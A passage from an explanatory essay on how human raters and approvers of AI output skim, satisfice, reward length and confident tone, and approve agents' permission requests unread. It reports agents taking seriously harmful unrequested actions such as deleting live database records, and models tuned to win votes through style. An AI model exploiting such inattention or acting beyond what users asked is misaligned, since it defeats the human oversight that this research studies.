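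They also skipped more words in the answers they rejected (about 22 on average) than in those they chose (about 16). These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping than the 55% figure does, since 45% of a typical answer in the study would be about 60 words. The researchers suspect that people recognise a weak answer early and stop reading it. Participants may also have rejected some answers because the best material came at the end and they didn't read that far.

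A rater who stops reading early may miss something that would have redeemed a rejected answer, or something that should have ruled out a chosen one, like the advice to add vinegar. The second mistake is worse for safety because the reward model then learns to score the dangerous answer highly.

In 54% of trials, participants re-read something. In 38%, they re-read the answer they eventually chose, and in 25%, the one they rejected. When they re-read anything, the chosen answer was usually the last thing they looked at. De Langis and colleagues think people were confirming their choice. Re-reading could still catch a mistake, but people who re-read to confirm a choice may not be looking for one.

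The texts in this study were short. The average answer had about 136 words, and the prompt and both answers together averaged 356, or about a minute and a half of reading at Brysbaert's average speed. The researchers also removed the longest tenth of the material. If people skip the ends of 136-word answers, they probably skip more words in a 500-word answer, although nobody has repeated the experiment with longer answers.

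Even without a deadline, pay may have encouraged participants to skip the ends of answers, because doing so raised their hourly rate. They earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The comparisons contained 3,000 to 3,500 words in total, which take 13 to 15 minutes to read once. Someone who read every word would therefore have earned at most $12 to $14 an hour, before counting time spent on the tutorial and on deciding.

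The blurred screen may have changed how people read. In a pilot study, some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, and slower reading gives people a reason to skip text. Others felt it helped them concentrate. People may also read more carefully when they know software is recording them. The 55% is therefore only a rough guide to how much raters read on an ordinary screen.

### Does reading less make the judgements worse?

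In the same study, De Langis and colleagues compared pairs of raters who chose the same answer with pairs who chose differently. Raters who agreed had dwelt on 58% of the words and those who disagreed on 57%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the judgements, though they accept that raters may sometimes overlook relevant information.

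The result counts against the worry that skimming makes raters choose almost at random, because those who read less should then have disagreed more. But raters can agree and still be wrong. Suppose three raters compare the mould answers and all stop after the third paragraph of answer A. They see thorough, tidy advice, and all choose A. A fourth rater who reads as far as the vinegar chooses B, which lowers the agreement and makes the careful rater look unreliable.

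The study has no correct answers to compare the judgements with, so it can't show how often this happens. The two groups also read almost the same amount (58% and 57%), so comparing them gives little evidence of what would happen if raters read everything. When one answer in a pair is plainly bad, raters can read very little and still agree, and these easy pairs could hide any harm that skimming does on the difficult ones. An experiment that used answers with known faults and made some raters read to the end would settle more than any further measurement of agreement.

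Agreement was low in any case, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Participants matched the original dataset's choices 59% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The original developers had reported 63% agreement with their own raters, so the blurred screen doesn't seem to have produced unusually poor judgements. People often disagree about which of two answers is more helpful, so skimming may not be the main reason for the low agreement.

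Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The most likely explanation is that close decisions take longer. A company that discarded slow judgements as unreliable might therefore lose many of the difficult comparisons, which are increasingly the ones left to people as AI judges take over the easy ones.

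### What skimmers take in

PreferRead shows where people look but not what they remember. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, tested students' memory of articles adapted from *Scientific American*, each about 3,000 words long and spread over eleven pages on a screen. In the first experiment, 32 students had a little over five minutes per article, so they would have had to read 600 words a minute to finish. They skimmed one article as they liked. For the other, they could see only the first or second half and read it at their normal speed. Afterwards they judged whether 54 statements fitted the whole article.

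Skimming worked better than reading half the text for main ideas, but not for minor details or inferences, which are conclusions the reader has to draw from information in the text. For instance, the article on attention disorders gave rates of the disorder in identical twins and in other siblings, and the student had to work out what the difference implied about the role of environment.

An evaluator has to notice the advice about vinegar in answer A and then infer what happens when the two liquids mix. Someone who skims might never make that inference and still summarize the answer fairly, as recommending ventilation, gloves and a cleaning solution, but that summary would be a poor basis for choosing it.

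A second experiment gave the comparison group the first or second half of every paragraph instead of half the article. This time the skimmers had no significant advantage. Eye-tracking showed that they spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and more time on paragraphs near the top of the page and on earlier pages. Duggan and Payne explain this as satisficing (settling for something good enough), in which a skimmer reads a passage until it stops yielding useful information fast enough, then jumps to the start of the next one.

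This method makes sense when writers put the important points first, as style guides advise. In a later analysis of eye movements, *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne found that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information, which improved their memory of the text. In the 2009 experiments, though, "important" meant important to the article's general meaning, as rated by other students. For an evaluator, the most important sentence may be one that is wrong, and paragraph openings and headings don't show where the errors are. Clear opening sentences in a chatbot's answer may even make a skimmer more likely to miss a mistake further down.

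Skimmers may be less selective with shorter texts. Duggan and Payne review earlier experiments, including four by Masson in 1982 with texts of 400 to 1,000 words, in which faster reading harmed memory for important and unimportant points about equally. Duggan and Payne used longer articles themselves, partly because short ones give skimmers little chance to predict what comes next. A typical chatbot answer is closer in length to Masson's texts, so a rater who rushes through one may lose main points as well as details.

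In the first experiment, students were also more inclined to answer "True" after skimming, whether or not the statement was true. Perhaps a vague memory of a topic makes any statement about it seem familiar. In the second experiment, skimmers and the comparison group showed no such difference, so the effect may depend on the choice of comparison group. All the participants were university students, who probably read better than most chatbot users.

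### A very fast reader

Researchers sometimes notice that a rater is working too fast and have to decide what to do. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is unusually open about one such case. Seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, making six choices for each pair, one overall and five on qualities such as authenticity and empathy. The researchers had selected the students from 70 applicants for their English, their interest in the research and their experience reviewing stories.

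Each pair of stories totaled about 1,070 words. At Brysbaert's average of 260 words a minute for fiction, reading both takes about four minutes. The median time per pair across all seven raters was 5.2 minutes, which leaves roughly one minute for six choices, a quick but plausible pace.

One rater spent a median of 108 seconds on each pair of stories. Reading both stories in that time would have required about 590 words a minute, even if the rater had made all six choices instantly. Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute. Miles Tinker, a psychologist who measured reading speed for decades, considered 500 words a minute "very fast reading" even for easy material. The rater probably skimmed at least half of the pairs.

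The researchers kept the data, explaining that the rater was an English major and a professional reader whose pace stayed steady throughout. But someone can skim at a steady pace, and professional experience would have to roughly double a normal reading speed to account for the times.

They also recalculated the results without this person, and the share of votes for the reasoning models changed by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the quality judged. This check can detect a rater who pulls the result in one direction, but a rater who hasn't read the stories could pass it. Across all seven raters, the reasoning models won 55.2% of the overall votes. A rater who tossed a coin for every pair would have given them about 50%, and removing that rater would have changed the overall share by less than one percentage point.

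The seven raters agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (alpha = 0.07). The November 2026 version of the paper attributes this mainly to differences in taste, and notes that most raters' overall choices followed the qualities they seemed to value. But a rater who formed a quick impression and answered all six questions to match it would also look consistent. The more cautious September version says noise may have contributed, and puts the effect of removing the fast rater at roughly two to four points.

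Each rater received $100 for all 60 pairs, or about $19 an hour at the overall median pace. The fastest rater averaged 131 seconds per pair and so earned about $46 an hour. A flat fee gives every rater an incentive to work quickly, though nothing suggests that the fastest rater set out to exploit it.

### Approving requests without reading them

Deadlines and low pay don't fully explain why people skip text, because people also skip it when working for themselves. Permission requests from AI agents are an example. A request may be only one line long, and the person who approves it often owns the files at risk. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, though that figure alone doesn't show how many they read.

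Users' settings are more direct evidence. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request. Most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through a general programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

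62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. These users approved commands before the commands existed, so they could not read what they were approving.

The same people do scrutinise some of what the agent writes, since they reject far more of its plans than of its permission requests. Plans come up occasionally and determine what the agent will do next, while permission requests can interrupt other work dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users seem to save their attention for the text where it is most likely to be useful, much as Duggan and Payne's skimmers did. Rejecting a plan doesn't prove that someone found a mistake, though, because the user may have wanted something different.

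In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Nothing told them to watch for danger, which makes the test more like ordinary work. Some testers probably never read the command, and others may have read it without recognising what it would do, but their poor result doesn't distinguish these two failures. Their decline over long sessions suggests inattention, but nobody tracked their eye or mouse movements as de Langis and colleagues did.

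Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated checks. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose which kind of approval to use, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on. The percentages don't apply to ordinary use because the sample included only flagged sessions. Still, requiring a person's approval failed to prevent some serious harm outside the laboratory, where users' own work was at stake.

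## Do haste and weak reading add random error or a consistent tilt?

Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the company planted among their permission requests. Tossing a coin over each request would have stopped about half, so something evidently pushed the testers towards approval.

Collecting more votes averages out random errors, which favour each answer about equally often, but it does not remove a consistent tilt towards one kind of answer.

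### A hundred raters, thirty of them careless

In a hypothetical pair of answers unrelated to the mould example, A is better and B is longer. Careful readers choose A 80% of the time, but 30% of raters don't read carefully.

If those 30 choose at random, A gets half of their votes and 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of all votes. A still wins, but the developer needs more votes to be sure of it. A majority of five careful readers picks A 94% of the time, compared with 85% for five readers from the mixed group. Getting back to about 94% takes 13 readers from the mixed group, or 2.6 times as many labels. The number of votes needed is proportional to p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)², where p is the probability that a single vote goes to A.

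Now suppose the 30 careless raters always pick the longer answer. A gets only the careful readers' votes, which make up 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the total. If more than 37.5% of raters behave this way, A loses the majority. At 40%, it gets 48% of the votes, and hiring more raters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A would win about 34% of contests with 101 votes, about 10% with 1,001 votes and practically none with 10,001.

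The table shows what each kind of carelessness does to the Bradley–Terry score gap, which is A's score minus B's.

| Careless raters | A's share if they choose at random | Score gap | A's share if they always pick B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 77% | 1.21 | 72% | 0.94 |
| 30% | 71% | 0.90 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 37.5% | 69% | 0.79 | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 | 40% | −0.41 |

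Random choices shrink the gap but never reverse it. A smaller gap still does some harm, because training then pushes the chatbot less strongly towards answers like A. The gap probably shrinks most for dense technical answers, because raters are more likely to guess about those than about simple ones.

A developer can't identify the problem from the totals. A 71% share for A could mean that 30% of raters choose at random, or that 11% always choose the longer answer. Asking raters to judge the same pair again would help detect those who choose at random, because they contradict themselves half the time. It would miss those who always choose the longer answer, who do more harm but are perfectly consistent.

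### Good enough answers

Jon Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) applied satisficing, which Duggan and Payne later used to explain skimming, to survey answers. When a good answer would take a lot of effort, some people give one that is merely acceptable. They may search their memory incompletely or with a bias, or not search it at all.

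Krosnick's examples of shortcuts include choosing the first option that seems reasonable, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, giving everything the same rating and mentally tossing a coin. Only the coin toss is random in the sense used here. The others tilt answers in a direction that depends on how the researcher asks the question.

Designers can use this dependence to neutralise some tilts. If a rater always picks the first acceptable answer, software can shuffle the order so that each answer comes first half the time. The shortcut then adds random error across the whole dataset instead of a consistent tilt. Shuffling doesn't correct a preference for long answers, because an answer's length doesn't change with its position.

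According to Krosnick, people are more likely to satisfice, or take shortcuts instead of answering carefully, when a task is harder and when they have less ability or motivation. All three conditions apply to a weak reader who is paid a flat fee to judge a long technical answer. The theory therefore predicts more shortcuts on the outputs that developers increasingly reserve for human evaluators.

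The evidence that low ability leads to satisficing seems firmer than the evidence that low interest does. *Satisficing*, a report from the long-running American General Social Survey, found the behaviour more common among people with less "cognitive sophistication", but no more common among people who considered the topic unimportant. Interest in the topic is only one source of motivation, though, and for a paid rater the deadline may matter more.

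Satisficing can also make data look better than it is. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* describes an experiment that randomly assigned university students and paid respondents from a survey website to questionnaire formats meant to differ in difficulty. Inflation can arise because someone who ticks "4" all the way down the page gives perfectly consistent answers.

### Agreeing by default

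Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the habit of agreeing with any statement. They can detect it by giving one group a statement and another group its opposite. If most people in both groups agree, some are probably agreeing by default.

If acquiescence is a form of satisficing, it should be more common among people with less education. In 1991, Alwin and Krosnick cited earlier experiments by Schuman and Presser that showed little sign of education changing the effect of question format, but Narayan and Krosnick pooled a large number of such experiments in 1996 and found that acquiescence was stronger among the least educated. However, education is only a rough guide to reading ability, and less educated respondents may also defer more to an interviewer.

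Default agreement matters little when an evaluator chooses between two answers, since there is no statement to agree with, but it matters a great deal when the evaluator sees one output and an "approve" button, or a rubric item that asks whether the answer is accurate. If careful evaluators accept 20% of wrong outputs and the other 30% of evaluators accept everything, the false positive rate rises from 20% to 0.7 × 20% + 30% = 44%.

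The same evaluators also raise the acceptance rate for correct outputs. If careful evaluators accept 80% of correct outputs, adding the automatic approvers raises that figure to 86%. A company that checks only this rate would think its evaluators had improved.

Haste may lead even good readers to agree by default, like the students in one of Duggan and Payne's experiments who leaned towards "True" after skimming.

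### Four seconds or fifteen

Time pressure can also change what people think they are judging. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) asked 359 online workers whether people in short stories had broken a rule. In one story, Mary forbids shoes in her house to keep it clean. A guest in spotless new shoes would break the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a barefoot guest with filthy feet would do the opposite.

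Each story had three statements, and participants saw each statement for five seconds. The researchers randomly assigned some people to answer within four seconds and others to wait at least fifteen. The table shows how often each group said that the person had broken the rule.

| What the person did | Answer within 4 seconds | Answer after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the wording and the purpose | 94% | 96% |
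| Broke only the wording | 52% | 67% |
| Broke only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
| Broke neither | 7% | 6% |

Hurried participants gave less weight to the rule's wording. In the clear cases, the 96% in the top row fell only to 94%. If haste had simply made people guess, that figure would have moved further towards 50%. With 30% of them guessing, for instance, it would have fallen to about 82%.

The two conflicting cases moved towards 50%, so we can't completely rule out guessing. But guessing alone would produce these numbers only if hurried participants guessed in roughly 70–90% of the conflicting cases and hardly ever in the clear ones. A change of criterion is the simpler explanation, and it fits other experiments in the paper, in which people's moral disapproval influenced whether they thought someone had broken a rule.

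*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reanalyses the same human data and estimates the size of the change. Breaking the rule's wording raised the share of "yes" answers by 48 percentage points among hurried participants and by 66 among those who answered after a delay. Breaking its purpose raised the share by 39 points among hurried participants and by 24 among delayed ones. The original analysis found a clear change only in the overall weight of the wording, although it also found that hurried people were more likely to condemn someone who broke only the purpose.

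Besides having more time, the people who waited saw the story again while answering and had to explain their answers briefly in writing. Any of these differences could have drawn their attention back to the wording. An employer who gave raters more time but no reason to reread might therefore see a smaller improvement.

Raters work from written guidelines, so the result probably applies to them too. Lambert's rubric for a museum exhibition, for example, requires exactly five artefacts. A hurried rater may forgive a response that lists six excellent ones because it serves the purpose of the request, while a rater with more time would mark it down. The forgiving judgement is sometimes more sensible, but a developer who wrote the guidelines to enforce a particular standard would get data that reflects a different one, and hiring more hurried raters wouldn't correct this.

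Similar effects may occur when people judge others' intentions. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the weight people give to someone's state of mind varies with time pressure and with how much else they have to think about. Evaluators make this kind of judgement when they decide whether a user is asking about poisons out of curiosity or malice.

Some AI judges show the human pattern even though they don't get tired of reading. Nunes and colleagues told language models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for fifteen seconds. Neither instruction changed how long the models spent on an answer. The instructions had no effect on the answers of two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. The newer Claude 4.5 Haiku gave more weight to the wording and less to the purpose when told to wait, as people do. Replacing a hurried person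 with an AI judge may therefore not remove this tilt if the instructions mention haste.

### One rater, two scores

The experiments above measure groups, but Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for individual raters who contradicted themselves. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. For the other, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people on Prolific rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

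In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35. On three occasions, one person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common inconsistency is.

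PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but it has three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores for an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs show how similar inconsistency in individuals can have different effects on the average:

- Both prompts in one pair ask how to find weaknesses in an app by taking its software apart. About 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49. The individual swings largely cancelled out.
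- Both prompts in another pair ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. About 24% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, and this time the averages were 80 and 65. Most of the large swings evidently went the same way.

To compare raters across the whole dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

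inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same rater's scores

A rater's inconsistency ratio is near 0 if they gave similar scores to everything in a theme, and near 1 if those scores varied as much as a random selection of their scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, which looks like a consistent tilt toward leniency among inconsistent raters in this dataset.

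The paper's best-known result is that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix supports a figure of 11.3%. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, but only the first comparison measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

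Many of those labels were probably easy to flip because Li and colleagues favoured borderline prompts, aiming to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels. A typical set of safety prompts would contain a larger share of obvious cases, so fewer of its labels would depend on who voted.

Nobody knows whether the new labels are better than the old ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model. Their ratio can also make a careless reader look more consistent than a careful one, because PluriHarms mixes mild and severe prompts by design. Suppose one rater gives 90 to everything that mentions children, while another reads each prompt and gives scores from 10 to 90 according to how dangerous it is. The first rater has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. The second could easily have a ratio near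 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A skimmer who reacts to one alarming word could therefore pass the filter while a careful reader fails it. That skimmer would also give high harm scores, so the 13-point gap might partly reflect crude judgements by "consistent" raters. The gap is good evidence that the two groups judge differently, but it doesn't show which group judges well.

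Random answers on a rating scale can also look like leniency. If careful raters give a dangerous prompt 90 and 30% of raters pick a number at random, averaging 50, the average falls to 78. For a harmless prompt that deserves 10, the average would rise to 22. These errors don't cancel out as they would in a choice between two answers, because there is more room for error on one side of the right score than on the other.

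### How much of the inconsistency is poor reading?

People may contradict themselves because they read poorly, because they have no settled opinion or because the question is unclear. The political scientist Philip Converse proposed in 1964 that many survey respondents have no opinion and make one up to satisfy the interviewer. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the error was "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents".

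Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, tested 96 questions that American surveys had asked the same people three times. They estimated each question's reliability, the share of variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude. The average was 0.58, so on average more than 40% of the variation was random error. People with less schooling and older people gave the least reliable answers. Insofar as schooling reflects reading ability, this suggests that weak reading adds random error, though it doesn't rule out a consistent tilt as well.

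Alwin and Krosnick also expected a "don't know" option to improve reliability by letting people without opinions opt out. Among seven-point scales, questions with this option were less reliable (0.61) than those without it (0.81), after adjustment for the time between interviews. Scales with a verbal label on every point had a reliability of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for scales with labels only at the ends. Both results fit the idea that unclear questions reduce reliability more than missing opinions do. But both comparisons rest on the same 13 questions, only three of which lacked a "don't know" option, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

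Ghafouri and colleagues attributed most of the 44 PRISM cases to missing or unsettled opinions. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference, and 14 as preferences that the rater made up on the spot. They attributed only four to confusion about the task or failure to read. In one of these, the chatbot had just repeated the user's words, and the rater gave it 47 one time and 1 another.

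However, they had no direct evidence of what anyone read and relied largely on the content of each exchange. Eighteen of the 44 cases involved greetings, thanks and the like, which almost any rater can read. Poor literacy is very unlikely to explain those, although careless clicking could. Poor literacy might have contributed to any of the other 26, so the plausible range for its role is about 9% to 59% of the cases.

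In PluriHarms, education made no detectable difference to how consistent the 97 raters were. If poor reading had caused much of the inconsistency, less educated raters should have been less consistent. Less educated raters also gave slightly higher harm scores, as Li and colleagues found, whereas inconsistent raters gave lower ones. If the same weakness had caused both patterns, both groups' scores should have shifted in the same direction.

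This counts against poor reading as the main cause, but not very strongly. Many people with degrees read poorly, and the study didn't measure reading. The raters' recorded traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in harm scores, so even a real effect of education would be hard to see. Ghafouri and colleagues add that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but a weak reader who tries hard can pass many such checks. Most importantly, the prompts were only a sentence or two long, and a person who understands them may still fail to follow a 500-word answer.

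The ratings of the two reactor prompts hint that comprehension matters. Raters considered the prompt about "ignoring alarms" more harmful than the one asking to "maximize reactor power output" while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", which is harder to understand and sounds more like ordinary engineering. A rater who didn't understand the phrase about shutdown mechanisms would see a request for more electricity and give it a low harm score. The wording differs in other ways too, and a single pair can't show that comprehension caused the difference. But misunderstanding would tilt judgements towards lower harm scores, since evaluators can't mark a text down for a danger they don't recognise.

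## Do evaluators reward length and fluency?

A reader of the two mould answers can see within a second that A is longer and tidier than B, but not that A's advice is dangerous. Checking accuracy can take minutes, so an evaluator who reads poorly or in haste has a reason to treat a long, polished answer as thorough and correct.

Judging an answer by its length and fluency often works. People who know a subject well can usually say more about it, and a longer set of instructions may include a step that a shorter one leaves out. This shortcut works less well on chatbots, because they can write fluently and at length about almost any subject.

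### Why weak readers might prefer long answers, or short ones

In the 1980s, psychologists studied how people use length as a shortcut for judging arguments. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. When the exam wouldn't affect the students, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When the students expected to take the exam, extra weak arguments didn't help. In 1985, Wendy Wood and colleagues similarly found that longer messages did more to persuade people who could recall little about the topic, while better-informed people responded more to the quality of the arguments.

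Raters who have no use for the answer are much like the students who would never take the exam, and those who don't know the subject are like Wood's less-informed readers.

Evaluators may reward fluent answers because reading them feels easy. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. Well-organised prose may give a false claim the same advantage.

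These experiments suggest that weak or hurried readers will favour long and fluent answers. But long answers take more time to read, which could lead these readers to prefer short ones. At 175 words a minute, a 500-word answer takes nearly three minutes and a 100-word answer about 34 seconds. Dense text also puts some weak readers off, and someone who gives up on a long answer may well vote for the one they finished.

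Which tendency is stronger may depend on whether the evaluator needs the answer. A paid rater can choose a long answer without reading it, so its length adds little work. A user who wants to get rid of bathroom mould has to read the answer to use it. Paid raters would then be more likely than users to reward length, although users can also vote after a quick look and never read the answer they chose.

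### Confident answers and hidden errors

A confident tone can hide mistakes even from people whose job is to find them. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. They secretly added an instruction to some requests to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers on Prolific, all native English speakers with perfect approval records, then marked the outputs for seven kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 outputs themselves.

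The table gives the share of outputs with factual errors, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Share with errors, according to crowd workers | Share with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
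| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in the authoritative outputs as in the cautious ones. The crowd workers found fewer than a third as many errors in the authoritative outputs as in the cautious ones. They reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious outputs, but less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones.

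The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so their figures are rough, and they acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to check. None of these limitations would explain more than a small part of the tenfold gap.

Haste probably contributed. Workers received £0.60 per pair of outputs, and their median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. That left little time to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, which the instructions told them to do.

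The crowd workers reported errors about as often in outputs written in simple language (5.1%) as in complex ones (4.4%). If ease of reading alone made claims feel true, they should have reported errors less often in the simple outputs. Tone seems to have mattered more than readability, at least for native speakers.

More assertive outputs also got higher overall scores. One group of workers rated how assertive each output was, a different group rated its quality, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that tone raised the scores. Scores also rose with length until the outputs began to repeat themselves. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, refusing a reasonable request lowered an output's score more than any other fault, while factual errors had little effect.

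The models in this study are long obsolete, and their error rates are only of historical interest. The finding that crowd workers trusted a confident tone is probably less dated, since people haven't changed much since 2023.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) produced deliberately flawed answers and showed them to crowd workers, experts and AI judges. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had bad grammar. Anyone can see that an answer is short, but finding a factual error requires knowledge or research.

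People who check carefully also miss errors. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with ones people had written on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The programmers rated 56 pairs. All 12 tested code from at least one answer, and seven looked up terms they didn't know, but they still failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers.

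Seven of the 12 said afterwards that ChatGPT's clear and comprehensive explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between knowing the topic and catching the error. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a real relation.

The programmers in this study didn't generally prefer longer answers, though. In a larger sample of 517 questions, 77% of ChatGPT's answers were wordier than the human ones, but the programmers chose the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers as more concise and more useful. When they did choose ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT's style seems to have helped persuade them to accept those wrong answers.

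In an approval task, the evaluator has no second answer for comparison. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. An evaluator who gains confidence this way will probably approve more wrong answers.

### Length in public votes

Some of the largest collections of human choices come from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site estimated how much of a model's score came from the style of its answers. It extended the Bradley–Terry model by giving length a score of its own:

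P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A − γz))

As before, r_A and r_B are the two models' scores. The new term z measures how much longer A's answer is, and γ measures how much voters reward that difference. Before rescaling, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. If A's answer has 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and B's has 500, this value is about 0.02. If they have 40 and 20, it is about 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would hardly notice the difference in the first pair.

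The same calculation estimates the models' scores and γ together from all the votes. If long answers win more often than the models' scores would predict, γ is positive. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. LMSYS calls this method style control and adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

The coefficient for answer length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

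LMSYS doesn't define the scale of these coefficients. If one unit is a standard deviation, the usual choice, an answer longer by a fairly typical margin gets 56% of the votes against an equally good one. The result would be the same if 12% of voters always chose the longer answer and the rest ignored length.

This effect is too small to make a much worse answer win. Suppose that voters who ignore length would choose the shorter of two answers 80% of the time. The length effect reduces that to 76%. But if they would choose the shorter answer only 55% of the time, the length effect makes the longer answer win narrowly, with 51% of the votes. Leading models are often about that close in quality, so a modest preference for length can change their ranking.

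In 2024, controlling for style lowered OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone lowered Grok-2-mini to 15th.

LMSYS cautions that its analysis is observational. Some long answers deserve to win, for example because they explain each step of a calculation. Style control can't distinguish this kind of length from padding, so it may take credit away from a model that explains things properly. The coefficient therefore measures how strongly length is correlated with votes, and voters' bias accounts for an unknown part of that correlation.

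The effect also varies by task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena noticed different style effects in answers based on web searches. It stopped applying style control by default to the leaderboard for those answers while it studied the effects.

In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and it found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. It corrected for this as it does for length, by adding a term to the regression. Position is easier to correct for than length because it has no bearing on an answer's quality.

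### Tuning a model for votes

Developers can take advantage of voters' taste in style. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it promoted the high Arena rank of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download later ranked far lower.

That same month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended style control to emojis and emotional tone. An AI model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment, the experimental Llama model and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

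Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. Emojis made almost no difference (−0.004). In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This figure doesn't adjust for length or model quality, so it overstates the effect of cheerfulness alone if the more cheerful models also wrote longer answers.

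The Llama episode shows that a version tuned for conversation can rank far above another version of the same model, but it doesn't show which traits led users to prefer it. The tuned version may also have been more useful in conversation. Still, a company that chooses between versions by users' votes can end up with a chattier product without anyone having decided to build one.

### Votes in an ordinary chat

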